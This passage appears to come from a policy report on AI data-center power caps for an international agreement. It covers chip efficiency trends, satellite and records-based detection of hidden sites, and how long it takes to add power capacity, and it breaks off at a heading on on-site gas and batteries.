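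Other tests found smaller gains or none. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) trained a weather model on four H100s and on four of the older A100s. The H100s finished 25 percent sooner but used only 4 percent less energy, and with 16 chips the two types used the same amount. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) found that the B300, a newer version of the B200, processed less than half as many images per joule on one image-recognition model and a third as many on another. The B300 was more efficient only on the one model that kept both chips at full power, and on the others it was often idle.

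These results suggest that an operator who runs old software on new chips may see little of the advertised gain. But a company training a very large model has strong reasons to adapt its software to the hardware, so the peak trend is probably a better guide to what the companies of most concern could do under a cap.

### Lower precision, better software and better algorithms

Hardware efficiency measured in one number format leaves out several other ways to get more from a megawatt.

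The move to shorter formats is the easiest to quantify. H100 systems became common in 2023, and NVIDIA brought Vera Rubin into full production in 2026. On the figures above, the computation available from 100 MW rose between those years by a factor of 1.6 in 16-bit format (17 percent a year) and 3.5 in 8-bit format (52 percent a year). This compares just two products from one company, but it suggests that designers are now concentrating on short formats. Epoch AI describes a similar split in the speed of individual chips. Raw operations per second rose about 20 percent a year, while special circuits for matrix multiplication and shorter number formats supplied the rest of the improvement.

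Better software gets more useful work from the same chips. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 improved by up to five times in a single month. This is a vendor's best case, and such gains are probably largest just after a model comes out, before engineers have tuned their software for it. In the formula, some of the gain comes from higher utilization and the rest from fewer operations per answer.

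A regulator who tracks only FLOP can also miss much of the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Running agents depends heavily on how fast chips can read their memory and exchange data with other chips, which FLOP figures don't measure. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of inference performance. It doesn't give a rate of improvement per megawatt, because the chips' total power was also growing.

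Better algorithms let a model reach a given ability with fewer operations. A common estimate is that algorithms for language models become about three times as efficient each year, although critics of the method behind it think the rate is closer to 30 percent. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, but that decline also reflects cheaper hardware and better software.

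If algorithms improved threefold each year on top of a 34 percent gain in hardware, the effective value of a fixed number of megawatts would grow about a thousandfold in five years. If algorithms improved 30 percent a year instead, it would grow about 16-fold. Caps on chips or on training FLOP have the same problem, so it is not a reason to prefer either of them to a power cap. A power cap would probably slow algorithmic progress somewhat, since finding better algorithms takes computing power. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs.

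### Five years under a fixed cap

If hardware efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the computation available under a fixed cap grows by a factor of gⁿ in n years. To hold computation constant, the cap has to shrink to 1/g of its previous level every year. The table starts from a 100 MW cap and uses the two Epoch AI estimates, the one from Pilz and colleagues, and a hypothetical yearly doubling in which shorter number formats and better software add to the hardware trend.

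| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation after five years, fixed cap | Yearly cut to hold computation constant | Cap after five years of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3.2 times | 21% | 31 MW |
| 34% | 4.3 times | 25% | 23 MW |
| 40% | 5.4 times | 29% | 19 MW |
| 100% | 32 times | 50% | 3 MW |

Even a cap that stayed fixed would have a large effect, because AI companies have increased their computing capacity mostly by adding power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-center power in both 2024 and 2025, and that its computing power, including gains from better hardware, grew about fourfold a year. With power fixed, better hardware alone would have increased computing power by about a third a year. Over five years, computing power would grow about fourfold at that rate, compared with roughly a thousandfold without the cap.

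The table assumes that every owner always has the newest chips. Under a cap that fell 25 percent a year, an owner who kept the same H100s would have to switch off a quarter of those still running each year. Only owners who kept replacing their hardware could hold their computation steady. A declining cap therefore favors companies that can afford new chips and countries that are allowed to buy them.

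### Errors in a schedule written in advance

Writing the yearly cuts into the agreement would be convenient, but negotiators would have to predict efficiency years ahead, and a small yearly error compounds. Suppose they assumed efficiency would rise 34 percent a year and cut the cap by a quarter each year. If the true rate were 43 percent, the top of the confidence interval from Pilz and colleagues, companies would have 38 percent more computation after five years than negotiators intended. At 25 percent, the bottom of the interval, companies would have 29 percent less. If companies moved to 8-bit training and efficiency rose 52 percent a year, they would have 87 percent more than intended.

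A confidence interval for a past trend also doesn't allow for the trend changing. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that. A schedule written in 2000 to hold computation constant, using the older rate, would have cut the power cap to a tenth of its original level by 2005. Efficiency would have risen only 3.6-fold, leaving users with about 36 percent of the intended computation. Efficiency can also jump suddenly, as it did in uranium enrichment when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion and greatly reduced the electricity needed.

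Companies would notice at once if the cap turned out too tight, and would press their governments to leave the agreement, but they would have good reason to keep quiet if it turned out too loose.

One remedy is to agree on a method for setting the caps instead of fixing them in advance. Each year, inspectors would test the best chips on sale and use the results to set the next cap. The parties would still have to agree on a benchmark and a number format, and a company that designs its own chips might conceal how efficient they are. Even so, measuring last year's efficiency is much easier than predicting efficiency five years ahead.

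### How owners would respond to a cap

A cap would also change how owners use power, so past trends may be a poor guide to what happens after it takes effect. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 at full power for five years would cost about $3,000. At those prices, an owner has little reason to save power if it means slowing the chip down. Under a binding cap, the owner can still buy more chips but can't use more power, so output per watt matters more than output per chip.

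One response to a power limit is to run more chips, each at lower power. Slowing a chip's clock allows it to work at a lower voltage, and the energy needed to charge its internal wires rises with the square of the voltage. Up to a point, slowing the chip therefore cuts its power use by a larger percentage than its speed.

Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, measured how power limits affect performance on 16 H100s and 16 H200s, a version of the H100 with faster memory. They ran each test 50 times on every chip at each limit from 200 to 700 W, in steps of 100 W. On matrix multiplication, the main kind of arithmetic in AI training, each step from 500 to 700 W added only about 10 percent to performance. Lowering the limit from 700 to 500 W therefore cuts a chip's power by 29 percent and its speed by about 17 percent, so it does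 16 percent more work per watt.

That advantage can disappear once the rest of the server is included. An H100 at full power needs 1.42 kW of IT power, including 700 W for the chip itself. If the other 720 W stays the same, lowering the chip's limit to 500 W reduces total power by only 14 percent while the work falls by 17 percent, so the site gets slightly less computation per megawatt. Fans and some other equipment would also use less power, so the true result is probably close to even. Ujeniya and colleagues used double-precision arithmetic on single chips, and training a large model may behave differently.

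Older tests on AI models found larger energy savings for the chips themselves. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022) trained the language model BERT on 16 V100 chips with their power limit lowered from 250 to 150 W. Training took 8.5 percent longer and used 12 percent less energy. *From Words to Watts* (2023) lowered the limit on A100 chips from 250 to 175 W while they ran a language model with 65 billion parameters. The model took 6.7 percent longer on average to run and used 23 percent less energy.

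Power limits can be set lower for inference than for training without losing much speed. When a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the chip spends much of its time waiting for memory, so slower arithmetic has little effect on speed. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) found no loss of speed in this phase on H100s limited to 400 W. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that newer Blackwell chips answering one request at a time produced about 48 tokens per second at every limit from 600 down to 400 W. At 300 W, their speed fell by a factor of 3.1 and the energy per token rose 2.5-fold.

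Those Blackwell chips drew only about 420 W with a 600 W limit, so lowering the limit to 500 W would have saved no electricity and freed no capacity under a cap on metered power. Under a cap on rated power, it would have freed 100 W per chip if inspectors accepted software limits.

NVIDIA already sells software that helps companies short of electricity run more chips on the same supply. Operators normally reserve enough power for every rack to run at its maximum at once. The software moves unused power between racks and lowers the power limits on individual chips. In inference tests on racks from the generation before Vera Rubin, it cut the power reserved for each rack from 125 to 90 kW without reducing output, so the same site could power 39 percent more racks. NVIDIA projects up to 40 percent more GPUs for Vera Rubin but is still testing the software on that generation.

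Data centers could also get more computation from each megawatt by reducing waste. According to NVIDIA, losses in the racks take about 10 percent of a typical site's power, and failures, restarts and pauses to save a run's progress waste another 10 percent.

A second response would be to replace old chips sooner. Without a cap, an old chip is worth running as long as its output is worth more than the electricity it uses, but under a cap it also takes up power that a new chip could use to do more. An owner who replaced a hall of H100s with Vera Rubin racks could get 1.6 times as much 16-bit computation, or 3.5 times as much 8-bit computation, from the same power. The old chips would still work, and the owner could store them or sell them to a buyer outside the agreement, so other governments would want to know where they went.

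If a power limit made customers care mainly about power, more chip designers would probably use larger chips at lower clock speeds, as Meta did with its MTIA chip. In 2024 that chip could already do 2.1 × 10¹² FLOP per second per watt on paper, 50 percent more than the H100. There is less to gain from better cooling and power delivery. NVIDIA gives a PUE of 1.25 for its Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, and even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would allow only 10 percent more computation per megawatt than Vera Rubin's.

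Most of these gains can happen only once, since an owner can't recover the same spare capacity twice. But they would come in the first few years, on top of the usual improvement in chips. If a government based its first cap on how companies use power today, companies would probably get considerably more computation out of it than the government expected, especially for inference.

### Will physical limits slow the gains?

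Supporters of a fixed cap could reply that efficiency can't keep improving forever, so the cap would eventually hold computation steady without being lowered. Chips do have physical limits, but how soon this would happen depends on how close those limits are.

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They began with Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing one bit of information. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps ten to a hundred times more energy than that. They estimated that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and multiplied that number by a range for the energy of one switch. They then added the energy of charging the wires between transistors, which depends on the wires' length and the voltage. They found that leakage current was small enough to ignore.

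Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this equals 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the limit could easily be anywhere from 40 to 1,000 times that of the H100.

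If efficiency improves by 34 percent a year, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit about 18 years after the H100, around 2040, and the lower estimate after about 13 years. A Vera Rubin rack at full power does about 1.1 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 1/400 of the central estimate, although the rack figure includes processors and other parts that Ho and colleagues left out.

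A stronger version of the reply is that progress could slow long before it reaches the limit, as it did around 2000. An industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects that the spacing between transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. Number formats can't keep halving in length either, and Ho and colleagues treat 4 bits as the shortest useful length. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies build modern facilities from the start, so the large savings that came from leaving inefficient server rooms are no longer available to them. Future gains have to come from chips, models and better scheduling.

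These are good reasons to doubt that the recent pace in short formats will last. But efficiency gains would have to slow dramatically for a fixed cap to hold computation steady. Even if efficiency improved by only 15 percent a year, less than half the rate Pilz and colleagues found, computation under the cap would double in five years and quadruple in ten. The estimate from Ho and colleagues also applies only to conventional chips. They excluded reversible computing, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat, because it would require a very different kind of chip. A cap that lasted for decades would give companies an unusually strong reason to try building one.

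## Whether a large data center can be hidden

Governments can enforce a power cap only on data centers they know about. If a state could build a large one in secret, it could comply at every declared site and still exceed its limit.

An observer who suspects a violation has to find the site, estimate its power capacity and establish that it holds AI chips. Satellite images are very good for finding large sites and fairly good for estimating their power capacity, but they show little about what chips are inside.

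### Signs visible from outside

Construction is the easiest stage to see. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, taken every few days, are too coarse to show equipment but clear enough to show bare land and new roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers searched images of Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers there. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Without visible equipment, though, a finished data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. Small ones don't stand out by size either. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a 10 MW facility fits in about 2,000 square meters, roughly the size of a supermarket.

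Analysts can also trace transmission lines to a site's substation. From above, a substation in the United States usually looks like a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. In China, a building often covers everything but the cables. Analysts can roughly estimate the most power a site can receive from the size of its transformers, but steel mills and chemical plants also have large substations, and a substation looks the same whether the site uses all of its capacity or none.

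Cooling equipment is the most distinctive sign. At most modern AI sites it stands around the buildings or on the roof, as rows of rectangular units with fans on top. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling that data centers of different sizes need with what ordinary buildings have:

| Data center | Usual outdoor cooling | How common the equipment is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
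| 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices use the same units |
| 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have them |

A row of cooling towers beside a supermarket-sized building is unusual enough to investigate. The equipment at a 1 MW data center would not stand out, and a 0.1 MW data center fits inside a shipping container.

Infrared sensors can show whether a site is running, which an ordinary photograph usually can't. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* described infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centers. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips and coolers run continuously. Thermal images from the Landsat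 8 satellite have 100-meter resolution, so a large building may fill only a few pixels. DataCentreNews UK reports that the company SatVu offers thermal images with 3.5-meter resolution. Blast furnaces and cement kilns, which SatVu also plans to monitor, give off heat too, so a hot building is not necessarily a data center.

A data center's backup generators usually stand in a row beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. Hospitals and factories have some backup generators too, but few other buildings need dozens. A site that generates all its own power can also be recognized by its fuel supply. At 40 percent efficiency, generating 100 MW from diesel would take about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks, so a large site would almost certainly use gas, which is normally delivered by pipeline.

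Water use is a weaker sign of a data center. Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so cooling towers that removed 100 MW of heat by evaporation alone would use about 3,600 cubic meters a day. Farms, paper mills and power plants can use as much. Low water use doesn't rule out a data center, since air-cooled sites such as Stargate Abilene need far less.

Permits and utility records can identify a site. In the United States, developers normally need air-quality permits for backup generators, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. A utility can also look for customers whose demand stays high day and night. At 10 MW and above, this search would find a manageable number of sites, but not all of them would be data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500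 MW, and note that refrigerated warehouses and some factories also run around the clock. A 0.1 MW data center is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

### Estimating power from fans and permits

Epoch AI works out a site's power from the heat its cooling equipment can remove. The method has five steps.

1. Researchers buy satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimeters or better, identify the type of cooling, and count the units and their fans.
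2. A statistical model estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Epoch's researchers built the model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. They multiply by the number of units to get the site's total cooling capacity.
4. They divide by a "cooling overhead", because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is IT power.
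5. They multiply IT power by the PUE they expect at peak load, usually 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners, to get the power of the whole facility.

One building at Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which implies 211.7 MW by the industry's standard conversion of 4,396 watts of cooling for every three gallons per minute. With a cooling overhead of 1.1 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the building would have 191 MW of IT power and 230 MW of total power.

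Air-quality permits also help in estimating a site's power, because they list the number and capacity of its backup generators, which owners often size to carry the whole site. This estimate is becoming less reliable, because some of the largest AI sites now have much less backup power than they use. If researchers know the number and type of chips, they can calculate IT power directly, and Epoch AI trusts that method more than counting fans. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources, which put each building between 139 and 190 MW, and it settled on 147 MW.

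Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate. In practice the model has been more accurate. Its estimates were almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch's researchers knew the true capacity, and elsewhere they fell between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value. However, the researchers had adjusted the model to fit this reference data, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a test on new sites would be. Epoch's general margin of error, a factor of 1.4 either way, is a better guide to the model's accuracy.

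Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

A site that appears to have 100 MW of IT power could easily have 75 or 135 MW. So if the cap were 100 MW, images could expose a 300 MW site but couldn't prove that an owner had exceeded the cap by 20%.

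Governments analyzing the same image would want to reach the same figure, which may take more work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images.

### How much outsiders have found

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It gets this figure by comparing the capacity of the sites it has found with the capacity of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold.

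The other 54 percent is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on the largest sites, and generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and a list of suspects could probably find much more. But most of the owners in the database weren't trying to hide, and many had announced their sites. Epoch AI often starts from a news story or a company statement, so its coverage is little help in estimating how many secret sites a search would find. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of AI computing capacity.

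### The turbines in Memphis

xAI installed 35 gas turbines without permits at Colossus 1, its data center in South Memphis, and the city's mayor, Paul Young, made public claims about how many were operating. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, the law center and the aviation nonprofit SouthWings took thermal images of the site in April 2025. The images showed more than 30 turbines operating, which contradicted the mayor's claims.

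An ordinary photograph would have shown only that the turbines were there. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) later cited a satellite image from July 1 that showed at least 24 turbines still on the site the day before the county issued a permit for 15, but the image did not show how many xAI was using. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone footage of a second xAI power plant, in Southaven, Mississippi. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that the companies soon added six turbines to the original 27 there, after receiving a legal notice in February 2026.

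The law center opposed xAI and later represented the NAACP against it in court, so it had an interest in finding more turbines. But anyone can count turbines in an image, so this kind of evidence is useful between governments that don't trust each other. These turbines were easy to detect because the site's location was well known, they stood outdoors, and a small plane could fly close to them. A government hiding a data center could close the airspace. The images also didn't show how much electricity each turbine was producing, since a turbine at half load is also hot.

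### Establishing that a site holds AI chips

For known sites, Epoch AI usually infers the chips from the owner and the date. If Google opened a data center in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes it holds the Google chips available a quarter earlier. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the site at 237 MW of IT power and about 199,000 H100 equivalents, and names Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100 equivalents by late 2028. Power would grow by a factor of 1.7 and computing capacity by a factor of 4.5, so most of the increase would come from better chips, which are not visible from above.

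Analysts may not know an undeclared site's owner or opening date. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not always distinguish data centers from factories. A cryptocurrency mine has power lines, fans and heat output similar to those of an AI data center.

An agreement could still work if satellite images only had to justify an inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses such images to evaluate what states declare and to plan its visits. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend combining images with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector could identify AI chips in minutes, but the agreement would have to give inspectors the right to enter buildings that a government says are not data centers.

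### Published estimates of the chance of detection

In the most direct analysis by size, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers of about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately hides them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. Their main evidence is a 2025 project by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

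This is one small open-source project, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But recognizing a data center in an image is easier than finding one in a whole country. If a program screened a million large buildings and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state actively concealing a site would have difficulty hiding 100,000 H100 equivalents, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. They don't give probabilities. They also use sales records to set an upper limit on the number of hidden chips. They report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This limit is loose, because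 a million H100s would need a site of about 1.7 GW, larger than any in operation.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes an agreement in which the United States and China monitor each other's AI chips. The group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. These figures, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries act competently.

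Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centers, and the governments could trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records.

The remaining 1.5 percent could still be a lot of hardware. If 1.5 million H100 equivalents are at most 1.4 percent of the world total, the scenario assumes a total of more than 100 million. The diverted chips would need 1,250 MW of IT power at 1,200 H100 equivalents per megawatt, about the ratio expected at Colossus 2. The estimate covers only whether the chips are diverted, not the chance that the United States would find them later. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

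None of these figures is a yearly chance of detection, which negotiators would need to judge how long a site could stay secret. If other governments had a constant probability p of finding a site each year, their chance of finding it within n years would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 20 percent yearly chance would become 67 percent after five years. The yearly chance probably falls once construction ends, so a site that nobody notices during construction could stay secret for much longer than this formula suggests.

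Better chips also make small sites more important. A 10 MW data center filled with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks could do about as much 8-bit computation as 20,000 H100s. Even if analysts could find every site above 10 MW, the computation they might miss at smaller sites would keep growing as chips improve.

### Small sites, industrial surroundings and closed states

A state could divide a 1,000 MW project among a hundred 10 MW sites. Each would be close to the smallest site that analysts can identify in satellite images, but the state would have to keep all of them secret. If each site had an independent 5 percent chance of discovery, other governments would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. They might not realize that it belonged to a larger project, so they would have to investigate who supplied the site and what it was connected to.

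Power lines, cooling towers and heat are all normal in an industrial area. Analysts can use images to list candidate sites there, but they need other evidence to narrow the list. It helps to check whether a factory's electricity use fits its output. For example, a supposed metal works that draws 200 MW should be receiving ore or scrap and shipping metal.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a hypothetical underwater cluster with the computing capacity of 100,000 H100s and a power draw of 150 to 200 MW. In most open coastal water, thermal satellites probably wouldn't detect it, because the sea would dilute the heat. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

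Construction of an underwater data center would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables it would need. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater sites are a much harder way to evade a treaty than underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings.

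Closed states publish fewer permits, restrict their airspace and may control the utilities, so outsiders lose several sources of information, though they still have satellites. Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's Horinger data center in China in November 2026, and during the Cold War American analysts used electricity supplies to estimate how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching. But both cases involved known facilities. Finding no sign of an unknown data center in a closed state should be treated as weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in the United States, where a developer normally leaves a long public record.

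### Evidence from people and records

Supporters of a cap can reply that there would always be evidence besides images. Scher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a data center involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors, any of whom might reveal it. They also expect whistleblowers to come forward, because governments would probably sign such a strict agreement only when many people were worried about AI. That argument is strongest in countries where workers can safely contact a foreign inspector.

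Grid operators have to plan for large new customers, so they keep records of them. Suppliers of transformers, chillers and network equipment have records too, and Baker and colleagues note that data centers need many specialized components besides chips. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes combining such records with job advertisements, building permits and water data, much as banks look for money laundering. A warehouse with new chillers means little by itself, but inspectors have a good reason to visit if its owner has also applied for a large grid connection and is hiring data-center engineers.

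Even in a closed state, records can provide evidence about chips and their users that satellite images lack. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify purchases of at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips by universities and research institutes. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published.

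A government that relied on sales records alone could lose track of hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. But 660,000 H100s would need about 1.1 GW to run, so unless their owners have spread them across many small sites, many are probably in buildings large enough to spot by satellite.

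## How long it takes to add power capacity

Adding power capacity in the United States usually takes years, and the case for a power cap also depends on that delay. But developers spend most of that time waiting for a grid connection, and a few companies have found ways to avoid the wait.

### The usual route

A developer starting with bare land needs permits, a grid connection, transformers and other electrical equipment, a building with cooling, and chips. A site that generates its own power also needs turbines or another power source. Most of the times below come from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The figures for cables and large transformers come from an industry survey in the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*.

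| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | Varies widely |
| Grid study and connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years on average, up to 4 for large ones |
| Cables for the grid | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines for on-site generation | About 5 years |
| Building, cooling and chip installation | 1 to 2 years |

Many of these steps can overlap. While the utility studies the connection, the developer can apply for permits, order transformers and put up the building. If the connection takes seven years and everything else is done in the meantime, the site can open soon after that. If the connection took only one year, the developer would still be waiting for transformers, which take two to four years to arrive. Chips go in last, partly because they lose value in storage as better ones come out. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior,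 installing the racks and connecting the network takes about 150 days after the roof is finished.

Connections are slow because engineers must first check that the grid can carry the extra demand and work out which lines and substations need upgrades. Dominion Energy, the utility for northern Virginia's huge cluster of data centers, said in 2024 that a large connection could take up to seven years. Three to four years had been normal, according to Axios (2024). Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* reports that the longer wait applies only above 100 MW, which gives developers a reason to split large projects into smaller ones.

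The IEA reports that requests to connect large users in Texas grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* puts the total at about 410 GW by April, nearly five times the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Developers will clearly never build most of these projects, but engineers still have to study them.

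A region that is short of electricity also needs new power plants, which have their own queue for connecting to the grid. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) found that the typical US plant completed in 2024 had taken 55 months from its connection request to commercial operation, up from 36 months in 2015 and 22 in 2008. The wait may now be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025. These figures leave out the many projects that fail. According to the American Public Power Association, of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 percent was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent.

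US regulators are trying to speed up connections. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to reform their rules for large users or justify the existing ones, according to Industrial Info Resources' *FERC to RTOs*. One of the operators, PJM, responded in November with a plan to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). A faster study would help, but it wouldn't shorten delivery times for transformers.

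### How xAI built Colossus 1

xAI avoided most of these waits at Colossus 1 in Memphis. A company called Phoenix LLC bought the building, a former Electrolux appliance factory, for $35 million in December 2023, according to *The Factory That Changed Everything*. The public first heard about the project in June 2024.

Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, reports that the site had only 8 MW of grid power available in July 2024 and that the local substation could supply up to 50 MW. xAI was installing 100,000 H100 chips, which would need about 142 MW at full power (1.42 kW each), not counting cooling. It made up the difference with portable gas turbines fed by a 16-inch gas main.

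Epoch AI dates the launch of Colossus 1 to August 2024. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports xAI's claim that it built the first system in about 122 days and doubled it to around 200,000 chips in roughly 92 more.

The grid supply arrived later. In November 2024 the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region, approved 150 MW for the site. The site was receiving all of it by May 1, 2025, with 150 MW of batteries as backup, according to the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reported that about half the turbines still had to stay to power the second phase. The TVA board didn't approve grid power for that phase until February 2026.

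The 122 days therefore cover only the fastest part of the work. It took about eight months from buying the building to running the first chips, and about 17 months to get 150 MW from the grid. That is still far quicker than the usual route.

Some of xAI's advantages would be hard to repeat. The company used an existing factory across the street from a 1.1 GW gas power plant. The county health department told reporters that it regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, according to the encyclopedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that large gas turbines need permits even for temporary use. A government building its own secret site could ignore rules like these, but it would still need a suitable building, turbines and gas.

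### Building at gigawatt scale

Colossus 2 is the best test of whether the same approach works for a much larger site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that the sites it tracked took, or were expected to take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of total power. xAI's 12-month projection for Colossus 2 was the shortest. xAI again used existing buildings and its own gas supply. *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports three converted buildings across its Memphis-area sites and a 1.2 GW gas plant.

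Epoch AI expected five sites to pass 1 GW between January and July 2026. Its November estimates suggest that New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW by that month and that Stargate Abilene was close. Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fayetteville site rank below Abilene, so they had probably missed their dates. The estimates are too rough to confirm this for any one site, but a delay of several months is short compared with a seven-year wait for a grid connection.

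### On-site gas, fuel cells and batteries

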